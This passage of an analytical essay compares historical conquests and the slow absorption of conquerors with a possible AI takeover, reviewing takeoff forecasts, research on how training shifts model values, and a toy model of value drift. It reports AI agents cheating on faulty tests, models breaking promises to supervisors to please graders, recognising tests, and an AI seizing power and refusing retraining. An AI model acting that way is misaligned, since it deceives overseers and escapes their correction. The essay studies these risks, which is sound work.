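In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which the winner persuades people to obey and uses the allies gained in each victory to help win the next. He suggests that people with AI advisers might likewise defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge. This is more plausible than a war between humans and robots, but its speed would depend on human choices. If most governments refused to follow an AI's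 advice, the AI would lack the equivalent of Cortés's allies.

The choice of cases also favours speed. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He defended his choice by saying that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires there, and both fell. That is a fair reply to the charge that he picked the winners, but two empires are a very small sample.

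The end dates of these conquests are also unclear. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had set up as a puppet, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572. P is less than a year if it ends with the emperor's capture, and forty years if it ends when no remaining opponent could reverse the conquest. In Mexico, as a reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out, the Spaniards at first governed through local nobles and existing tribute systems, and took a very long time to establish direct rule. By the strict definition of decisive power, these conquests took much longer than the famous dates suggest.

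Like Pizarro, an AI could capture a government before making its own position secure. It would have some advantages over him, since it could copy itself and, if it thought much faster than people, plan far more in each calendar year. But the precedents support a P of a few years only for the beginning of a takeover.

The table compares takeoff with the later step to decisive power. A dash means that the source gives no interval.

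| Scenario | Length of takeoff | From ability to decisive power | The source's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Minutes to days | Possibly almost none | Gives no numerical odds, but expects any takeoff to be explosive |
| Bostrom's moderate takeoff | Months or years | – | Gives no numerical odds |
| Bostrom's slow takeoff | Decades or centuries | – | Thinks it less likely than a faster one |
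| Christiano's gradual takeoff | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | – | Treats a faster takeoff as possible but less likely |
| *AI 2027*, worse ending | Under a year | At most about two and a half years | An author calls it an 80th-percentile fast scenario |
| Davidson and Houlden's software explosion | Over three years of progress in less than one | – | About 60 per cent, if AI can do all AI research |
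| Lifland's odds in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast | Under one year, or under three | – | 30 per cent for under one year, 60 per cent for under three |
| November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues | Best human researchers replaceable in 2027, and all white-collar work possibly before 2028 | – | 35 to 65 per cent for white-collar work before 2028; possible modelling errors |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Do not assume that superintelligence follows | No figure, but human and organisational change sets the pace | Take the automation of AI research seriously |
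| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No sudden takeoff necessary | No figure; power passes by small steps | Gives no timetable |
| Takeover with human allies, after Kokotajlo's conquistadors | No great lead in ability necessary | About two years to take Tenochtitlán; forty to complete control of Peru | Calls the cases suggestive, not proof |

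## Experiments on how quickly AI models' values change

The forecasts above concern only P, the time to decisive power. Researchers can partly measure how quickly a model's values change by saving copies of the model during training and testing how each copy behaves. In these experiments, a model's apparent values change within minutes, hours or days, whereas most of the historical changes took generations. But the experiments measure shown values, which a model expresses in its answers and actions during a test. Its held values, which would still guide it if nobody were checking or rewarding it, are much harder to measure.

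### How training shapes behaviour

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a piece of text. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word throughout a large collection of text. After each batch of text, a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions, and each adjustment is called a step. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers then train the model on questions with good answers. Many also use preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can use what it reads during a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same weights.

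Moral distinctions appear early in pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes tests in which simple classifiers read the internal activity of 37 saved copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. By step 1,000, the classifiers could pick out sentences with a morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". By about step 5,000, they could also pick out sentences whose moral meaning depended on several words together. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven pretrained models in its sample already distinguished five kinds of moral concern, and that later training altered these distinctions but did not create them. These results concern moral knowledge and do not show when a model acquires values, since it could tell betrayal from a greeting without favouring either.

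### Which stage sets the values

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects the model's own conduct. They compared versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned choice, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own aims. After ordinary pretraining, the model picked the misaligned choice 45 per cent of the time. Adding about 1 per cent more text, describing AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, reduced this to 9 per cent.

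The difference remained after identical fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the figures were then 34 and 9 per cent. Adding the extra text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Many of the added documents described the same situations as the test questions, which would make the effect look larger, but the effect was just as strong on questions with no matching documents. The test only involved choosing between two written options, which is very different from handling real power.

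Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four open models through the stages after pretraining. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on eleven subjects, including immigration and the death penalty, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early. In one run on 255,751 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the run, or about 540 steps. They saved copies of the model only every 500 steps, so the change may have come sooner.

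Preference training usually changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the better and worse answers in common datasets differ more in style than in values. They call the changes minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained the models on those, some methods changed the models' opinions considerably.

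Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Versions with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored about the same on its safety tests as the final versions. The researchers warned against assuming the same of other models, and OLMo2 may be an exception. According to *RoleConflictBench* (2025), OLMo2 put benevolence first in 37 per cent of family dilemmas after pretraining, 64 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 83 per cent in its final version.

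Two models can stay different even if they change quickly at the start of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Some were built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma, and both kinds were trained on the same human preferences. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual freedom and success, while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship. The gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

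If the half-life had been constant, the gap would have kept shrinking. In other runs, about 100,000 preferences offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but models built from a third family, Qwen, remained different from both. Single words are a crude measure of values, but the result resembles the history of the Manchus, who changed a good deal under Chinese influence while remaining a separate group.

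### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health or law. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o recommended robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

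Wang and colleagues traced much of the change to a pattern of internal activity that also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such patterns in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a little bad advice is enough to misalign a model because it has already learned from human writing how villains behave.

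Far fewer than 6,000 examples can be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its test answers were misaligned. A random 5 per cent of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect in 19 training steps, but 1 per cent was too few. Mixing in good examples weakens the effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the answers were wrong for health advice, and three-quarters for code.

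Further training can also reverse the change quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviour was still slightly above its original level after 180 steps.

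*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in such experiments a change in style can be mistaken for a change in values. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to cure it, and it even seemed to resist a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared. This does not refute the earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who used a different model and different data.

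The usual measure of misalignment, a single rate, is also rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that this rate depends on the judge and the questions, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways. A model's behaviour after fine-tuning also depends partly on what it was like before. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in misaligned models' scores from internal activity recorded before the harmful training.

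### Cheating that spreads among agents

An AI model's behavior can change without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Cheating included writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test required.

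In experiments with one OpenAI model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

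Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the next round 11 per cent of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 per cent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

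Of these experiments, this one comes closest to newcomers picking up their neighbours' customs, but the agents probably did not acquire a lasting value. Their weights never changed, and some may have copied the cheat because it showed them a method that worked. The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

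The effect could last longer if developers trained new models on the output of old ones. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person reading the numbers would have seen nothing wrong with them.

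### Training time and a human generation

Most of these researchers count steps or examples, but these can be roughly converted to calendar time. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, for each of their models. A single chip would take more than two years, but 1,000 chips could in principle do the work in 20 hours, and the last tenth of it in two hours. If Bhatia and colleagues' four chips were about as efficient, their 540 steps took less than an hour. The shorter fine-tuning runs would take minutes.

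| Change in shown values | Amount of training or contact | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned choices are 9 per cent instead of 45, in Tice and colleagues' test | A whole pretraining run | 20 hours on 1,000 chips |
| Answers on immigration become more neutral, in Bhatia and colleagues' test | About 540 steps | Under an hour on four chips |
| Bad career advice makes a model broadly misaligned, in Paulo and colleagues' test | About 295 examples | Minutes |
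| Secure code reverses misalignment, in Wang and colleagues' test | 35 steps of four examples | Probably minutes |
| Cheating spreads from one agent to 30 per cent of a network, in Vaid's test | Four rounds of work | Not measured in hours |

A human generation of 25 years is more than ten thousand times as long as the 20-hour run. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly AI models can change, because the largest models take much longer to train and someone has to prepare the data. Tice and colleagues, for example, used nearly 15 million synthetic documents. Even so, retraining a model plainly takes much less time than a conqueror's grandchildren take to grow up.

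The pessimistic argument would fail if A were a few hours, but retraining is a different process from absorption. In most of these experiments, researchers decided which values they wanted, prepared the examples and changed the weights. The Normans became English by living among the English, without anyone planning it. Talking to millions of people doesn't change a model's weights unless its developers decide to train it on the conversations.

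Even training on real conversations with people may not teach a model what those people think. The models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat conversations learned to imitate the chatbot's replies, and they probably became neutral because those replies usually were. Fast retraining is therefore most useful before a takeover, while people still choose the data.

Fast training can also make a model's values worse. The 295 examples of bad advice caused damage as quickly as good examples repaired it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that text written by people can cause damage too. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular caused more. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, however, extra text about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices only from 45 to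 51 per cent, a much smaller change than good examples produced. That is encouraging for developers who choose their data carefully, but it gives no reason to expect a model to improve by itself.

### What a behavioural test can show

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave the same when the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second version on documents in which the two preferences were reversed.

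Both versions then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The early copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late copy the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during the run. A test of whether the model would falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

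Højmark and colleagues also tested four copies on harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later copies sided more with the grader against users and developers, although the trend was weak or uncertain in some tests. None of these copies was a finished product, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have affected the models in ways unrelated to the grader.

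Someone who had tested only the version that broke its promise 9 per cent of the time would have thought it fairly honest. A good result on an ordinary test therefore can't show why a model behaved well, or whether it would do so for a different reward. In Google DeepMind's comparison, reinforcement learning hardly changed Gemini's scores, but it could still have changed the reasons behind them. Bad results are more informative, since they show that a model will misbehave in at least one situation.

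Models can also recognise a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, the model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Examining a model's internal activity can help reveal changes that tests miss. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw the pattern linked to dubious characters become more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. But they knew which pattern to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved openly.

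Historians have a similar difficulty with the Iranian nobles who converted to Islam to keep their rank, but they can look at what the families did after the reward was gone. Nobody can do this for an AI that has taken power. Højmark and colleagues point out that some models might seek a grader's approval only to achieve another aim, and would have no reason to keep seeking it once the grader could no longer affect them.

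## Does faster thinking shorten or lengthen absorption?

An AI that had taken power could refuse to let people retrain it. It might still change, as the Normans did, if it kept learning from its own thoughts and from the people around it. How long this would take depends on which part of absorption is slow. If it is thinking, a mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person should need a hundredth of the time. Faster thinking doesn't help if the slow part is dealing with people, because they would still respond at their usual speed. The AI would then spend far longer alone with its own ideas between meetings.

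### How culture passes between people

*Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematical study of cultural evolution to two models that the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published in 1973. The models treated a custom or belief rather like a gene, except that a child could get it from people other than its parents. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman later developed this idea into a general theory in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*. People can learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other members of the older generation (oblique transmission) or from others of their own age (horizontal transmission). *Vertical and horizontal transmission* explains that researchers took these terms from the study of disease.

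Learning from parents is slow because it has to wait for births. If each generation of children loses half the difference between their parents and the neighbours, the half-life is one generation, about 25 years. Learning from peers can be much faster. If adults lost 1 per cent of the remaining difference every month by dealing with their neighbours, half of it would disappear in less than six years. The theory does not guarantee this pace. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024) note in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* that in these models change through peers and unrelated elders can be rapid if contact is frequent.

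Estimates of how much people learn from their parents depend on the method of study. Tsimane' adults in Bolivia credited their parents with about half of the skills on a researcher's list. When researchers instead watched Aka adolescents in the Central African Republic, parents accounted for only 14 per cent of the learning they saw, and adults from outside the family for 38 per cent. Hewlett and colleagues think both methods have weaknesses. Adults looking back remember their parents as teachers because parents introduce most skills in early childhood, while an observer who follows an adolescent for a few hours misses those years.

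Parents may shape values more than they shape most other traits. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* describes a survey in which Cavalli-Sforza and others asked biology students, their parents and their friends the same questions. Students resembled their parents most in religion, with a correlation of 0.57, and next in politics, with 0.32. These are the subjects on which a ruler's views matter most to the ruled, so conquerors' adoption of local values may have depended more on new generations than their adoption of local manners did. But the sample had only 203 students with answers from both parents, and families also share a town, an income and a church, which could make their members alike without any teaching.

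New AI models arrive much faster than children grow up, which removes one of the slow steps in human absorption. But absorption also depends on who teaches the new generation. A Norman baron's child often had an English mother or nurse, while a new AI system could have an older AI system as its main teacher.

Groups also press individuals to conform. Hewlett and colleagues describe how BaYaka women in the Congo Basin mimic and laugh at a man who boasts. When many people push one person in the same direction, that person has to conform and the group's customs change little. A few AI systems among many people might come under similar pressure to become more human, but an AI surrounded mainly by copies of itself would be under pressure to stay as it was.

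Some researchers have argued that culture changes faster when everyone learns from one powerful person, such as a teacher or ruler. Seki and Ihara's mathematical analysis casts doubt on this as a general rule. Ghazan's conversion in Persia shows that this can happen, but only if the ruler changes first.

### An equation for language shift

Language offers a rare chance to fit a model of contact to real data. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, consider a population in which everybody speaks one of two languages, X or Y. If x is the share that speaks X, then

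dx/dt = c(1 − x)·x^k·q − c·x·(1 − x)^k·(1 − q)

The first term represents people who switch from Y to X, and the second represents those who switch from X to Y. The number q, between 0 and 1, is the status of X, meaning the social and economic opportunities it gives its speakers. The exponent k measures how strongly people prefer a language that many others speak, and c sets the overall pace of switching.

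Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to the decline of minority languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. To their surprise, k was about the same everywhere, with a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.25. In the four cases they plotted, the status of the declining language ranged from 0.26 to 0.46.

With these values, one language always drives out the other, and the winner depends on status and the initial number of speakers. At the average exponent, a language with a status of 0.4 survives only if more than 79 per cent of the population speaks it at the start. Even a conquering class of 2 per cent of the population would spread its language to everyone if the language had a status above about 0.77.

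French was the language of the court, the law and the great estates in medieval England, but English replaced it. The model can account for this only by giving French a lower status than its place at court suggests. The model may be wrong for England, because it assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, and a peasant might rarely have met a French speaker. It also leaves out bilingual people, though many educated people in England spoke both languages for generations. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) reports that other researchers soon challenged the equation on both geography and bilingualism. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, and they found that a government could stabilise one in the model by raising the weaker language's status as it declined.

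In the equation, c affects how fast a language wins but not which one. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* drops c by choosing a different unit of time. If everyone in a society made decisions 100 times faster, the same language would win in a hundredth of the time.

Speeding up only one side of the exchange can change the outcome. Suppose two languages have equal status, but people start giving up X at 100 times the old rate while still taking it up at the old rate. Mathematically, this is the same as cutting the status of X from 0.5 to about 0.01 and raising c. This shortens the competition and also determines which language wins.

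### How much faster an AI might think

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description in *Superintelligence* of a fast emulation, a working copy of a human brain inside a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

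Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence. He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, made up of many minds working together, and from one that simply thinks better. A summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, gives two reasons to expect high speeds. Computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons, and their signals travel about two million times faster than signals in the brain.

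These figures don't measure how fast an AI thinks, because the speed of a component is at most a distant upper limit on the speed of thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, but nothing useful finishes within one tick. On one common chip, even reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and a language model needs an enormous number of such operations to produce one word.

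Words per second is a better measure, though still a poor one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each producing 500 words a second. It equates this to 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at ten words a second. People speak at about two and a half words a second, so measured against speech, the AI would be 200 times as fast as a human.

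Models also differ in how much thought goes into each token, or word fragment. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counted the tokens that OpenAI's models used on coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than its predecessor with a third of the tokens. If tokens measured subjective time, Astra would have experienced a third as much time as its predecessor while doing the same work.

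The best models can also be slow. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's general index in November 2026 but averaged 45 minutes per task. It usually took more than four minutes to produce the first word of an answer. We can't tell how much faster or slower than people this is without knowing how long they would need for the same tasks.

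Forecasters sometimes avoid the difficulty by measuring finished work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder partly as an AI that completes coding tasks 30 times faster than people do, whether or not it thinks 30 times faster. That definition is sensible for forecasting AI research but helps little with absorption, because nobody knows which completed task would correspond to a conqueror coming to care about his subjects. The calculations below therefore use a speed-up of 100 as a round number, not an estimate.

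### If the slow step is thinking

On one view, faster thinking would shorten absorption, because conquerors change slowly when they have little time to reflect and spend most of it on other things. William the Conqueror was supposedly too busy to learn English, but a king who thought 100 times faster could have fitted three years of study into eleven days. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with his later book, suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If it also limits how fast a ruling class comes to understand its subjects, a mind running 100 times faster could complete 300 subjective years of reflection in three calendar years, which is no longer than many forecasts allow for takeoff.

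Faster thinking shortens absorption only if more thought moves the AI towards human values. In three years, a fast mind could study its subjects' laws, work through their moral arguments and notice where its conduct conflicted with them. But language models already have much of this knowledge, and they need not act on it.

The historical evidence that thinking leads to absorption is thin. The Yuan emperors had nearly a century to think about Confucian ideas but never fully adopted them. The groups that did change had mostly married their neighbours, shared a religion with them or needed their cooperation, none of which is a kind of thinking.

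### If the slow step is contact

FitzNigel thought that the free Normans and English had merged by living together and intermarrying. If absorption requires a century of living among people, a mind that thinks faster still has to wait a century. At 100 times human speed, it would experience that century as 10,000 years, longer than the time since the first cities.

Such a mind would have a great deal of time between contacts. It would wait more than eight subjective minutes if a person paused for five seconds before answering a question, and about a month if the person slept for eight hours.

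In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) uses standard economics and other social science to work out how a society of brain emulations, which he calls ems, might live. The *Introduction* puts the typical em at about 1,000 times human speed. The period he describes might last only a year or two by the calendar, but it would seem like several thousand years to most ems. Their economy might double every month, but a month would feel like about 80 years to them, so their world would seem more stable to them than ours does to us.

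Hanson's humans live far from the cities of the ems, and most are comfortably retired on their investments. The ems would find it hard to keep them company. Conversation becomes awkward once signals take longer to arrive than a mind takes to react, and Hanson calculates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Even among ems, those that run at different speeds develop different cultures.

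An em begins as a copy of a particular person, so it starts with that person's values. Hanson nevertheless expects ems to reject many values that people now hold dear. He argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than from adapting to new conditions, and ems would have to adapt to being able to copy themselves, end a copy after a few hours' work and live for centuries. His argument rests on economics and history because nobody has built an em, and he says some of the details are guesses. But if he is right about the general direction, starting as copies of people would not keep a fast society close to human values for long.

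Several things could reduce the gap between contacts. A fast mind could slow down to talk to people, as Hanson's ems can. If people could run as emulations too, contact could also speed up. Today's chatbots stop between messages, so no subjective time passes while a user sleeps. An AI agent that works for 45 minutes without human help is a little closer to Hanson's case, though its thoughts normally don't change its weights.

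The number of copies also matters. A million copies can talk to a million people at once, which a single mind could not do, however fast. If the copies pool what they learn, human influence on them could grow with their number until there are more copies than people willing to talk. The copies' influence on each other could also grow, and would continue to grow past that point.

### A model with both kinds of influence

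The two answers look like opposites, but both can be true at once. The following model is an illustration made for this text and is not a published result or a forecast. Let x measure an AI's values on a scale from 0, where its own tendency would take it if it were left alone, to 1, which stands for human values. Then

dx/dt = h(1 − x) − s·a·x

Here h is the strength of human influence per calendar year, a is the strength of the AI's own influence per subjective year, and s is the speed-up. Human influence pulls x towards 1, and the AI's own thinking pulls it towards 0. A faster AI does more of its own thinking in each calendar year, so the pull towards 0 grows with s.

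The AI stops changing when the two pulls balance, at x = h/(h + s·a). Its distance from this point halves every ln 2/(h + s·a) years. This half-life can be very short even if the AI settles far from human values.

Suppose h and a are both 0.00693, so that either influence alone would have a half-life of 100 years at human speed. The table shows what happens at higher speeds, first if human influence stays at its calendar pace and then if it speeds up as much as the AI's thinking.

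| Speed-up | Resting point, human influence at calendar pace | Half-life | Resting point, human influence equally faster | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 years | 0.5 | 50 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9 years | 0.5 | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 year | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5 weeks | 0.5 | 18 days |

If human influence per calendar year stays the same, making the AI think 100 times faster cuts the half-life from fifty years to one, but the AI's values end up almost exactly where they would have without any people. For this AI to reach 0.9, human influence per calendar year would have to be 900 times as strong as the AI's own influence per subjective year, compared with nine times for an AI thinking at human speed.

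The two simple answers are special cases of the same equation. If the AI has no tendency of its own, a is zero and the AI always ends at 1. With the same h, the half-life is 100 calendar years however fast the AI thinks. If human influence then speeds up along with the AI, the half-life falls to one year at a speed-up of 100.

An AI that starts out with mostly human values can lose more of them by thinking faster. Suppose its training leaves it at 0.8. At human speed, it would still be at 0.78 after five years. If it thought 100 times faster and human influence did not speed up too, it would fall to 0.4 within one year and 0.03 within five. So whether an AI could be safe because most of its absorption happened before it took power depends on how stable those early values are when it thinks for itself.

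### Whether stored writing can replace contact

Human influence could speed up if the AI learned from human writing, which it can read as fast as it thinks. In the model, the resting point then stays at 0.5 however fast the AI becomes. This is the strongest reason to think that speed might do no harm.

Books are a limited substitute for people, however. At Bostrom's 10,000-fold speed, an AI that took three seconds per book would finish a million books in about five weeks. It could then only reread them or wait for new ones. Old books record what people wanted when they wrote them. An AI can also misunderstand or ignore a book without objection or consequence, whereas a tenant could take a Norman lord to court.

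AI systems could also come to produce most new writing, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns. An AI that read everything would then mainly be reading the output of other AI systems, and what appears as human influence in the model would be the AI's own tendency fed back to it.

### Whether the influences stay constant

The model assumes that h and a never change, which is probably wrong. The conversions in Iran that Bulliet studied began slowly and then sped up, and the reward models built on Llama and Gemma drew closer for a while and then stopped.

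A more direct test is to train language models on their own output. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had a model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. They measured how consistently the text expressed similar meanings in similar sentence structures. With no selection of passages, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Two constant influences could not produce this rise and fall, because x would move towards its resting point without ever reversing.

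Minds may also become harder to change as they get older. Hanson expects ems to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, and in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he put an em's useful career at perhaps one subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective century passes in about five weeks, so people would have little time to influence such a mind before it became inflexible.

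Inflexibility could help people or harm them, because it preserves whatever values the AI has when it begins to think fast. Suppose both influences in the model halve every 100 subjective years. At a speed-up of 100, an AI that starts at 0.8 then ends at about 0.3 instead of 0.01, because it becomes rigid before its own thinking has removed all of its early values. An AI that starts at 0 stays below 0.01, and people can do almost nothing about it. Copying could undo the ageing, since an AI could go back to a younger saved version of itself, with the values it had then.

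### What an AI would tend towards by itself

The model also assumes that the AI's own tendency lies far from human values. If its own thinking would instead take it to 0.9, then at a speed-up of 100 it would settle at about 0.9, with a half-life of one year, and speed would be harmless or even useful. Someone who believes that all minds reach the same moral conclusions if they reflect for long enough would expect something like this, provided that human values were heading for those conclusions too. Once the AI is fast enough, where it settles depends almost entirely on its own tendency.

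Little is known about that tendency. In theory, when each learner in a long chain learns only from the one before, the chain ends up with the biases that every learner brings to the task, whatever the first one taught. Guo and colleagues found that some of these biases resemble human ones. When their models dropped rare forms of expression in favour of common ones, the pattern closely matched data from people, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence of a shared bias in language, and the models had learned from human text. But it doesn't show that a long chain of AI systems would keep human ideas of fairness or cruelty.

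AI systems can also develop customs of their own. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes populations of artificial agents that learned to communicate without any examples of human language and arrived at shared conventions. These agents were much simpler than a modern chatbot, and a convention about signals is far from a moral value, but they show that a population of AI systems can form a culture without people.

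An outside standard can slow the drift. In another version of their experiment, Guo and colleagues kept only the best 70 per cent of passages in each generation, judged by whether they were consistent and whether a reader could summarise them faithfully and answer questions from them. This stopped the link between meaning and structure from breaking down, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not. The judge was another AI model, so the standard need not come from people at every step. It did have to measure the right thing, and it is much easier to test whether a passage makes sense than whether an AI still cares about the people it rules.

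## Whether absorption after a takeover would still matter

The Normans subdued England in about five years and their descendants became English, whereas the Mongols took some sixty years to conquer China and their court never fully became Chinese. The Norman case shows that absorption can follow a fast conquest. Two cases can't show that speed makes no difference, especially since the Normans had much more in common with their subjects from the start than the Mongols did. If absorption can also follow a fast AI takeover, a takeover within two years would not settle what the AI went on to value. A pessimist would then have to show that people would not survive long enough to absorb the AI, that they would lose their influence over it, or that its values would stop changing.

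Even when conquerors are eventually absorbed, they harm the conquered in the meantime. Suppose the harm rulers do each year is proportional to the remaining difference between their values and their subjects'. If that difference halves every h years, the total harm equals h/ln 2, or about 1.44h, years of harm at the initial rate. That is about 22 years' worth for a half-life of 15 years and 72 years' worth for a half-life of 50. Half of the harm occurs within the first half-life. In England and China, much of the killing came even earlier than this model implies.

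### The north of England in 1069–70

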